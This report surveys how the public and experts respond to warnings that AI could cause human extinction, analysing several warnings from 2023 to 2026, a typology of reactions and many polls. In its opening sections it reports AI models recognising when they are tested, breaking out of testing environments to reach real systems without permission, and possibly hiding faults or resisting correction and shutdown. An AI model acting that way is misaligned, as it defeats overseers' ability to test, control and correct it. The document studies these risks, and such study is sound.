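# How the public and experts react to warnings that AI could cause human extinction

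## What the warnings say and how the reactions can be sorted

Since 2023, a growing number of AI researchers, company heads and campaigners have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Many people dismiss these warnings or expect things to turn out well anyway. Others campaign for laws and treaties. A few have proposed disabling the computers that AI runs on, and some have made money from the alarm.

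An *extinction warning* here means a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control from them. The definition includes loss of control because the people who give these warnings rarely separate the two outcomes. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, used typical wording in September 2026 when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

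The warnings are about future systems, not the chatbots people use now, and mainly about AI that escapes human control rather than AI misused by criminals or armies. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for analysing public talk about AI, distinguishes existential risks, which would come from a very powerful system at odds with human values, from "catastrophic" risks, which often involve people misusing AI for weapons or serious cybercrime.

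### The argument behind the warnings

The argument has three steps, and it needs all of them.

The first is that companies will build AI far more capable than anything that exists today. The warnings constantly refer to two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are working towards systems of this kind. People who give these warnings see them as urgent because the final steps could happen quickly. An AI that is good at AI research can help build a better AI, which can then help build an even better one. This is called recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)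 describes it as central to the fears of laboratory staff, who worry that once the loop starts, progress will speed up and become much harder to predict or control.

The second step is that such a system's goals may differ from ours. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers make a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well in training. Nobody writes down the goals (if that is the right word) that result. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Marks says developers have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" but nothing that reliably aligns a model.

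This step doesn't assume that the AI is evil or conscious. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI with no ill will toward anyone destroys humanity while turning the planet's resources into paperclips. Bostrom argues that a sufficiently able system pursuing almost any goal without limit would have a use for more resources and a reason to avoid being shut down. That could bring it into conflict with humans, who need those resources and might try to shut it down.

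The next claim is that humans could not correct the mistake. Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge cracks, they work out why and build the next one better. This works only if people survive the failure and the faulty object doesn't resist repair. An AI system with the wrong goal would be less likely to achieve that goal if someone gave it a different one, so a capable system might hide the fault or resist correction, and a much more capable one might succeed.

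People who make this argument cite two recent observations. First, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now recognise tests and think about being tested, which he calls "just a daily fact" of the work. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Second, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Marks stresses that no one had asked the models to do this.

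The break-outs are good evidence that today's models sometimes do things nobody requested and that barriers around them fail. They are much weaker evidence for the final step of the argument, because humans found out and responded. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. The argument is about a system for which that response would no longer be enough. According to Marks, the developers' plan for such a system, insofar as they have one, is to make each generation of AI better than humans at aligning its successor. The plan might work, but a flaw that humans miss in one generation could carry over into the next.

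Because the steps form a chain, their probabilities multiply, which explains much of the disagreement over numbers. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of superintelligence in the next few decades at 80%, the chance that its goals are badly wrong in that case at 50%, and the chance that humans then fail to correct it and die out at 25%. The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 10%. A second person who shares the first two estimates but puts the last at 1% gets 0.4%, so disagreement about a single step changes the result by a factor of 25.

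### Four warnings, from 2023 to 2026

The best-known warnings lean on this argument to very different degrees.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. They expressed the danger mostly as questions, such as whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace it. The letter's claim about extinction was fairly mild, and it drew attention for the demand to pause.

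Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that, by contrast, demanded nothing specific: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of the three frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability or date, which probably helped attract signatures but also left it open to different readings. Morris notes that some signatories may have wanted only to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period, while headlines suggested that credible people thought the end was near.

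The warning in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is specific. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent system would develop its own goals, could defeat humans to achieve them, and would be too complex for anyone to control. These are the steps above with every probability set close to 1, and Morris puts the book's overall figure at nearly 100%. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on thought experiments about extreme scenarios. That seems a fairer objection to the number than to the concern, because a thought experiment can show how a disaster might happen but cannot by itself show that every other outcome is unlikely.

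Coxon's warning was of a different kind. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives toned this down for the press but admitted their fear in private.

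The fullest account of the thread, CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, also gives Coxon's explanation of why the staff carry on. He thought many at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said no private company should be the one to make it. He saw some hope in agreements between American laboratories to slow down, which he thought the summer's break-outs had made more likely. But he thought preventing a worldwide race might take a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

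The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the commercial pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He worried about what a company in a race would do later.

People had resigned from AI companies with similar messages before, but drew much less notice. This time, unusually, serving staff agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was doing its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks added that more senior employees tended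 to be more concerned. Their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Outside Anthropic, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also said he saw a meaningful risk, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

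Even Amodei, the chief executive of the company Coxon had just left, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo, who recorded the remark in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), observed that they agreed on the problem but not the solution. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wanted to pace development without halting it.

Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not worked on alignment, so his own testimony carries modest weight. But much of what he wrote reported other people's beliefs, and his colleagues, who are best placed to know, confirmed it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, since they share the same arguments and the same office. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, and The Next Web notes that plenty of serious researchers would go far lower,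 some to roughly zero. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, which runs to 2036, whereas Coxon meant the end of this decade. Some coverage confused the two and made Hubinger's estimate sound more immediate than it was.

### David Wood's four reactions

The classification of reactions closest to this subject predates all of these warnings. David Wood, a British futurist who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, set it out in *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (23 February 2023), a post on his blog, dw2. He wrote it in response to a survey and to a video interview in which Yudkowsky guessed that AGI was 3 to 15 years away and held out very little hope.

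The survey ran in May and June 2022 and was limited to researchers with at least two recent papers in computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. Of the 327 people who completed it, 36% agreed, fully or weakly, that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

That result is striking because it came before the release of ChatGPT, but it is easy to overstate. The respondents judged whether a catastrophe was *plausible*, which a person can accept while thinking it very unlikely. A nuclear war would also, on most accounts, leave many people alive. So 36% is not the share of researchers who expected extinction, or even a catastrophe.

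Wood wanted to know what people do with such a figure, and he had seen four responses: denial, sabotage, trust and hustle.

Wood's examples of *denial* include the claim that engineers cannot reproduce the human mind because nobody understands it. He replied that people can build things they do not understand, as they built steam engines before they knew the laws of thermodynamics, and that the danger never depended on machines becoming sentient. He suspected that terror caused much of the denial he read online. He thought other people started from a dislike of the remedy. They reasoned that controlling AI would take a world government, which would be dreadful, so the risk can't be that bad. Wood's category is loose because it covers both frightened people and people with an argument, possibly a bad one, that new evidence could overturn. It makes more sense to call only the first group's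 reaction denial and the second's reasoned disagreement.

Wood used *sabotage* to mean stopping AI development worldwide. He took his main example from the Yudkowsky interview, in which, by Wood's account, Yudkowsky suggested destroying the large collections of specialised chips on which companies train AI. Wood's other example was paying the most brilliant AI researchers to lie on a beach and do nothing. That would slow the field down, but it would be legal and would need the researchers' consent. Wood doubted that it would work, since many of them want to cure cancer and not just make money. It is more useful to define sabotage narrowly as disabling, destroying or obstructing AI development, rather than persuading those who do it or decide on it. This definition excludes paying researchers to stop working.

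To explain *trust*, Wood asked readers to suppose that the chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2038 was one in ten. One person might find those odds acceptable while another finds them terrible. Both accept the same number, so they are not disputing the evidence, as people in denial do or claim to do. Wood's example of the first person was Ben Goertzel, the head of the AI company SingularityNET, who accused Yudkowsky of overlooking "currents of love and wisdom" in the world and hoped to build compassionate AGIs that would draw on them. Wood's other reasons for hope were that humanity has survived great dangers before, and that an AI that learns from human literature will find a lot in it worth copying. The AI might even work out the principles of morality unaided, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero worked out how to play Go, although Wood conceded that it would still have to choose to follow them.

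By trust, Wood means trust in humanity and in AGI itself, and he says little about trusting companies, regulators or courts. Three years later, people place much of their trust in those bodies, so from here on the word covers them too.

The last type, *hustle*, was Wood's own choice. By this he meant urgent, constructive work by people who find one-in-ten odds unacceptable and think there is still time to improve them. He suggested going back to the survey's respondents, asking for their reasons and testing those reasons against each other over several rounds. He also suggested finding out why the safety initiatives that followed two well-known conferences in 2015 and 2017 had achieved so little. He wanted research into how AI systems work inside, and ways of monitoring AI worldwide without autocratic world government. When a reader commented that campaigning was much less effective than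 disabling a dangerous project, Wood pointed to what activists had achieved against acid rain and drunk driving.

Wood's use of "hustle" has nothing to do with selling, but in everyday English the word can also mean a way of making money, often a slightly shady one. Extinction warnings have attracted that kind of hustle too, so this report calls Wood's kind "advocacy" from here on and treats commercial hustle as a separate reaction.

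| Reaction | Meaning | In Wood's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rejecting or ignoring a warning for reasons other than the evidence, such as fear or interest | Denial |
| Reasoned disagreement | Rejecting a warning because of an argument that evidence could change | Part of denial |
| Sabotage | Stopping AI development by disabling, destroying or obstructing it instead of persuading those who do it or decide on it | Sabotage, more broadly drawn |
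| Trust | Expecting a good outcome out of reliance on AI itself, its developers or existing institutions | Trust, mainly in humanity and AGI |
| Advocacy | Lawful effort to reduce the risk through research, campaigning or policy | Hustle |
| Commercial hustle | Using an extinction warning to sell products, attract investment or gain a business advantage | Absent |

Even with these changes, the list is incomplete. For instance, it has no row for people who believe the warnings and give up, or for those who believe them and would welcome human extinction.

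### Other ways of sorting

Several writers have divided up the same debate differently, mostly because they were sorting something else.

In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton sorts Western responses to AI into the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. He thinks people are grieving for the belief that intelligence belongs to humans alone, a loss he compares to the one Copernicus caused. People in denial insist that AI isn't real or isn't intelligent. He counts most policy work and the whole project of alignment as bargaining, and places people who expect extinction under depression.

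Bratton is perceptive about moods, noticing, for example, that the same audiences swing between hoping for salvation from AI and expecting an apocalypse. But his scheme is poorly suited to judging a warning, because it treats belief in the danger as a symptom before anyone has checked whether the danger is real. He grants that every stage contains some insight, but the scheme has no obvious place for a person who became worried after looking at the evidence and was right to worry.

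*AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on the blog Schneier on Security, describes three camps competing for lawmakers' attention. The doomsayers fear extinction. The reformers fight present harms, such as racist policing and sexist hiring software. The warriors talk about national security and competition with China, some sincerely and others for money. Schneier and Sanders side with the reformers.

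Their essay shows that one can resist an extinction warning without denying it, by thinking that other problems deserve more attention. Its treatment of extinction as a worry about the far-off future has dated. A reader objected under the post that many forecasters already expected human-level AI within ten years, and by 2026 Coxon was talking about the end of the decade. People may think he is wrong about that, but the complaint that he is neglecting the present for the distant future no longer fits.

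Morris's VET framework, from June 2026, is the most systematic of the three. VET stands for valence (whether a speaker thinks AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well they think it works) and trajectory (how fast they expect it to advance and spread). Combinations of these views produce four common narratives.

- Hype: AI is good, powerful and advancing fast.
- Doom: AI is bad, powerful and advancing fast.
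- Denial: AI is bad, works poorly and is improving slowly.
- Normalcy: AI is moderately useful and fairly harmless, and it will take decades to spread, as electricity did.

In Morris's framework, Hype and Doom agree about the power and speed of the technology and disagree only about whether the result will be good. This helps to explain how Altman and Amodei can be her examples of Hype and also have signed the 2023 extinction statement. Morris and Wood use the word "denial" differently. Morris means the view that AI does not work, so an enthusiast who thinks AI will soon be superhuman and refuses to consider its dangers is a denier in Wood's sense but the opposite of a denier in Morris's.

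Morris sorts stories about AI, while Wood sorts what people do after hearing a warning, which is more useful here. A person need not fit just one category, though. Bratton says of his own stages that real people do not stay in simple categories, and Wood unintentionally provides an example. In his section on hustle, he recommends exploring whether an AGI might arrive at good values by itself, a hope he had just classified as trust.

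Marks, who does safety research at Anthropic in the hope of making the worst outcomes less likely, is harder to classify. He has said in his own name that the technology his employer builds could cause human extinction within a few years, and he signed the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked for help in slowing development down. Signing the letter is advocacy, and the research also counts as advocacy under the definition above. But staying only makes sense if he expects his research at Anthropic to do more good than his presence at a company in the race does harm. That requires some trust in the company, or in what its researchers can still achieve, and he does not say how much he has. Coxon shared most of his beliefs about the danger but left the company.

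## What the public and researchers believe

Since 2023 pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI could end humanity, and the share who take the danger seriously has ranged from 7% to 73%. Some of that spread may reflect the events of 2026, but more of it probably comes from differences in the questions, which headlines tend to omit.

### The polls of September 2026

The most quoted poll is an online survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First, a London polling firm, ran for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic five days before it began, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had just called for slower AI development. When asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk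 AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Together these make 63%, which matches the total in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), though other reports rounded it up to two thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so presumably did not know.

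"Terrified" overstates the fear in these answers. The largest group of worried people chose "moderate", and people can consider a risk moderate without being very afraid of it. The answers also can't be converted into probabilities. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 3% might call that a significant risk because so much is at stake. The answers of the 17% are harder to discount. Taken literally, they are almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky's view and far more pessimistic than Hubinger's estimate of above 10%, which drew such a strong reaction.

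Public First also asked respondents why they thought AI leaders warn of extinction. About half thought the leaders believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

Two weeks later, on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% is the highest figure of the autumn, but the question was also the easiest to say yes to. "Could" and "potentially" each weaken the claim, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely could honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

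Some of the 73% may also have been thinking of a different danger from the one in most extinction warnings. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is closer to a fear of losing control of AI, but harm to people can fall far short of extinction. CBS also found optimism about scientific advances from AI, and that the public would rather slow AI development than stop it.

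### How the question changes the answer

The best tests of wording date from April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. YouGov, a polling company, asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. Critics objected that the preceding questions, one of which quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity", had put people in a gloomy mood.

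YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, between 7 and 11 April. This time the question about a pause came later, respondents could say that extinction from AI was impossible (10% did), and AI appeared in a list with eight other threats. In this poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as in the first. The order of the questions therefore does not seem to have distorted the figure, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

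AI ranked fifth of the nine threats. Two thirds of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many were concerned about world war. Pandemics worried 53% and climate change 52%. An alien invasion ranked last, but 25% were still at least somewhat concerned that one would end humanity. People apparently express concern to pollsters readily, so the figure for AI may not indicate serious worry.

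The results also suggest that people do not answer these questions by estimating probabilities. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. That is lower than the 46% for AI alone and much lower than the 66% for nuclear weapons, even though the general question includes both causes. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific, vivid event more likely than the broader event that includes it. When a later YouGov survey replaced AI with the much wider category of "a technology", the share who were concerned was no higher, at 41%.

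People's concern about a threat can also differ from how likely they think it is, though the two were close for AI. In the second poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were concerned about it. 62% thought an "act of God" was at least somewhat likely to do so, but only 42% were concerned, so many of them weren't very worried.

Pollsters get far lower figures when they make people choose among threats. In August 2025 YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult US citizens to pick up to three threats as "the most likely to cause human extinction". Robots or AI were picked by 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). The figure for alien invasion also fell, to 2%. The two polls were more than two years apart, but fear of aliens surely did not drop that much in that time, so most of the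 drop must come from the format. The question measures how people rank threats, and a person could put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and still think three other threats more likely.

This format can also distort comparisons between groups. In the 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, but this gap may not mean that Republicans were more worried about it. Far more Democrats used one of their three picks on climate change (56%, compared with 12% of Republicans), which left them fewer picks for other threats.

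The figure falls again when the question doesn't mention AI. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, whereas about 17% chose it from a list in a 2023 YouGov poll. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% naming it unprompted and only 38% choosing it from the list. This may be because people who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, while those with the list tended to pick two. The extra answers should raise the figure for AI too, which makes its fall more telling. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of extinction from AI until someone mentions it, or that they do think of it but fear looking silly.

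These results are also some of the few from outside the United States. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of such dangers, asked the same open question in two countries. Rethink Priorities reports that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. The results are similar across the three countries, which is some evidence that the low unprompted figure is not unique to the United States. But all three are rich Western democracies, and the responses predate the alarm of 2026.

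When surveys ask people how likely extinction is, the average can be much higher than most of the answers. In early June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%. The median was 15%, meaning that half the population would give about that or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. An estimated 13% would say exactly zero. A minority raised the average by giving very large numbers. Three people who answered 1%, 15% and 62% would produce the same average and median.

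A few weeks earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked about the same outcome with verbal answer options, and an estimated 66% of Americans thought it "not at all likely". Opinion is unlikely to have moved so far by June. Some people may regard 10% as "not at all likely", and others may pick a middling number when they have no idea. Either way, the June median is a poor basis for claiming that the typical American sees a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

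### Whether opinion has moved

YouGov has repeatedly asked people whether they are concerned that AI will end the human race. The share who said they were was 46% in April 2023 and 37% in March 2025, then 43% in June 2025, when YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens. With a margin of error of about four points, these results show a dip and a partial recovery, but no sign of growing fear over those two years.

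Pew Research Center (2026) has a longer series on a broader question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. By August 2023 it had risen to 52%. Between those last two surveys, ChatGPT had come into wide use and the first two well-known extinction warnings had appeared, so either could have contributed. The share has hardly changed since, with later surveys finding 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%.

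That last survey came before the break-outs and resignations of the summer and autumn. Quinnipiac asked both before and after them whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% said more harm, little different from March. But people could easily become more worried about extinction without changing their minds about AI in daily life, and there are signs that they did, such as YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September. The size of the increase is much less clear. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with YouGov's 43% from the year before suggests a jump of 30 points, but the change in wording from "will cause the end" to "could potentially threaten" might explain much of it.

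People also worry about more than extinction when they think about AI, but many still expect it to improve lives. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. Yet more Americans thought it would make the average person's life better (45.4%) than worse (34.9%).

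### Belief without priority

Some people think AI will probably end humanity but don't treat it as a pressing issue. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI.

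In a group of 100 typical voters, 27 expect extinction, but only two of those 27 rank AI among their top two issues. Six people in the whole group rank AI that highly, so the other four must have reasons besides thinking extinction likely, perhaps jobs or data centres.

| Out of 100 voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
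| Do not say it is likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of the voters who expect AI to cause human extinction rank it as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make a voter barely more likely to prioritize it. The comparison is rough because the published percentages are whole numbers, so the 2 could really be 1 or 3. But under any plausible rounding, few of the voters who expect extinction rank AI as a top issue.

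Still, "don't care" is too strong. Respondents could name only two issues, so a voter who ranked AI third would count among the 25. Few people would name nuclear war among their top two issues either, though most told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about it ending humanity. The answer "likely" is also open to doubt for the reasons above, since people can agree with a pollster's alarming suggestion without conviction.

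A similar gap had already appeared in 2023. From a survey that year, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that 68% worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. Since those figures add up to 127%, at least 27% of the public were in both groups.

The Argument polled voters three months before Coxon's resignation, and their priorities may have changed since. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, expected opinion to move quickly once people felt the effects of AI themselves. He compared it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so.

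### How fast Americans want AI to develop

Americans disagree about extinction, but few think AI should develop faster. YouGov (2026) found in May, before the autumn's warnings, that 71% thought AI was developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64% from a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, after the warnings. The survey was by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. YouGov draws its samples from a panel of volunteers, whereas AP-NORC uses a panel recruited by random selection, and their answer options may also have differed, so the lower figure does not show that the warnings reassured anyone.

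Two polls from late 2025 gave respondents starker choices. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News survey of registered voters. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter, published the other, a survey of 2,000 adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

| Poll | Date | Choice offered | Result |
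|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Fox News (Balara) | Dec 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| YouGov | May 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 71%, 27%, 2% |
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | Sept 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
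| AP-NORC (Labow) | Sept 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, about 25%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Support for stopping ranges from 30% to 64%, and the difference seems to depend mainly on whether people were offered a milder option. Quinnipiac offered a slowdown, and more people chose that than a stop. Politico offered only a pause or continued development, so anyone who wanted a slowdown had to choose one of those or neither. The Future of Life Institute asked whether people favoured a pause until the technology was safe, which sounds reasonable to almost anyone who hasn't thought about what proving safety would involve. The 48% and 64% figures therefore probably include many people who would settle for a slowdown, and CBS's headline is consistent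 with this.

The arguments in a poll question may affect responses less than the answer options do. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it cited the open letter and its fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Differences that small could be due to chance. An earlier YouGov poll found 69% support with the letter's wording, but YouGov ran it just after the letter came out.

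In the Politico poll, supporters of the two parties differed less on the danger than on what to do about it. At least a moderate risk to humanity was seen by 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's, and Landymore reports that the "almost certain" group was evenly split. A pause was favored by 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. AP-NORC found a wider gap on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing too quickly. The gap was slightly wider again in YouGov's September poll, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Trump has dismissed the warnings, which may have made some of his supporters less willing to describe the danger in strong terms.

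### What AI researchers think

The public's beliefs are weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, wrote of the Politico poll that majority opinion on this issue should not be treated as "a good proxy for reality". Researchers know far more about the technology, so their views ought to count for more, although nobody has a track record of predicting this kind of event.

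The best-known surveys of researchers come from AI Impacts, a small research group in California. In 2022 it wrote to more than 4,000 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Some estimated the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

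The 10% figure soon became the slogan that half of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of AI wiping out humanity. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in 2023 that it was based on 162 people's answers. Other critics argued that worried researchers would be more likely to fill in such a survey. The wording of the survey question is also a problem, because it combines extinction with permanent loss of power, and a researcher could think the second much more likely.

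AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited people from six publication venues instead of two and got 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and a new version of the question limited to the next 100 years had a median of 5%. The averages were higher, between 14% and 19%, because many researchers gave small numbers but some gave very large ones, as in surveys of the public. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

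Grace and her colleagues answered the complaint about response rates by explaining that they had limited what the invitation revealed about the survey's content, so worry about AI was less likely to affect who took part. They could not rule out this bias. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk negligible, about 6% to 8% of everyone invited would still have put it at 10% or more. The true share is probably a good deal higher, but the survey cannot show how much.

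The larger sample did not fix the problem with the wording. Extinction or disempowerment *through loss of control* cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment through AI of any kind, because it is a narrower event. Yet its median estimate was twice as high in both surveys. AI researchers seem to make the same mistake as YouGov's respondents, and their estimates deserve similar caution.

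In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, debate the risks for months and try to persuade one another. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both are well below the 15% that Rethink Priorities got from the public for the same date, but the public's most common answer, about 1%, lies between them.

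More recent surveys have focused less on probabilities and more on attitudes. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical term for the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip example. The sample is small and may not be typical. If the results are even roughly representative, many experts who reject the argument that AI could cause extinction, and many who accept it, have never encountered one of its main parts.

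Experts are much more positive about AI in general than the public is. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in the second half of 2024 and found that 47% were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, while 15% were more concerned than excited. In Pew's survey of the public that August, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. The AI Impacts surveys show that a researcher can be excited about AI and still see a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. All of these experts answered before the break-outs of 2026, and most answered well before AI could do much of the work of building its successors, so their answers are a weak guide to what researchers believe now.

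## Denial and how it differs from reasoned disagreement

Someone who puts the chance of extinction near zero may have thought hard about it, or may simply not want to think about it. Both people give a pollster the same answer, but only the second is in denial, because denial depends on why a person holds a view.

In *States of Denial* (2001), a study of how people respond to atrocities and suffering, the sociologist Stanley Cohen points out that many denials are true. A government that says there was no massacre may be right. Other denials are lies. Some fall between the two, made by people who half know something and avoid finding out the rest, like the villagers near a Nazi concentration camp who saw the smoke and didn't ask about it.

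Cohen's cases mostly concern things that have happened, but nobody can know today that AI will kill everyone. A person can still know, and avoid thinking about, the more modest facts that well-informed people are worried, that they have given reasons, and that some AI systems have done things nobody asked them to do.

### Three tests

Observers can't directly see why someone rejects a warning, so they have to infer the reason from how the person argues. It helps to ask whether any evidence would change the person's mind, whether they are responding to the actual warning, and whether they hold reassuring claims to the same standard as alarming ones.

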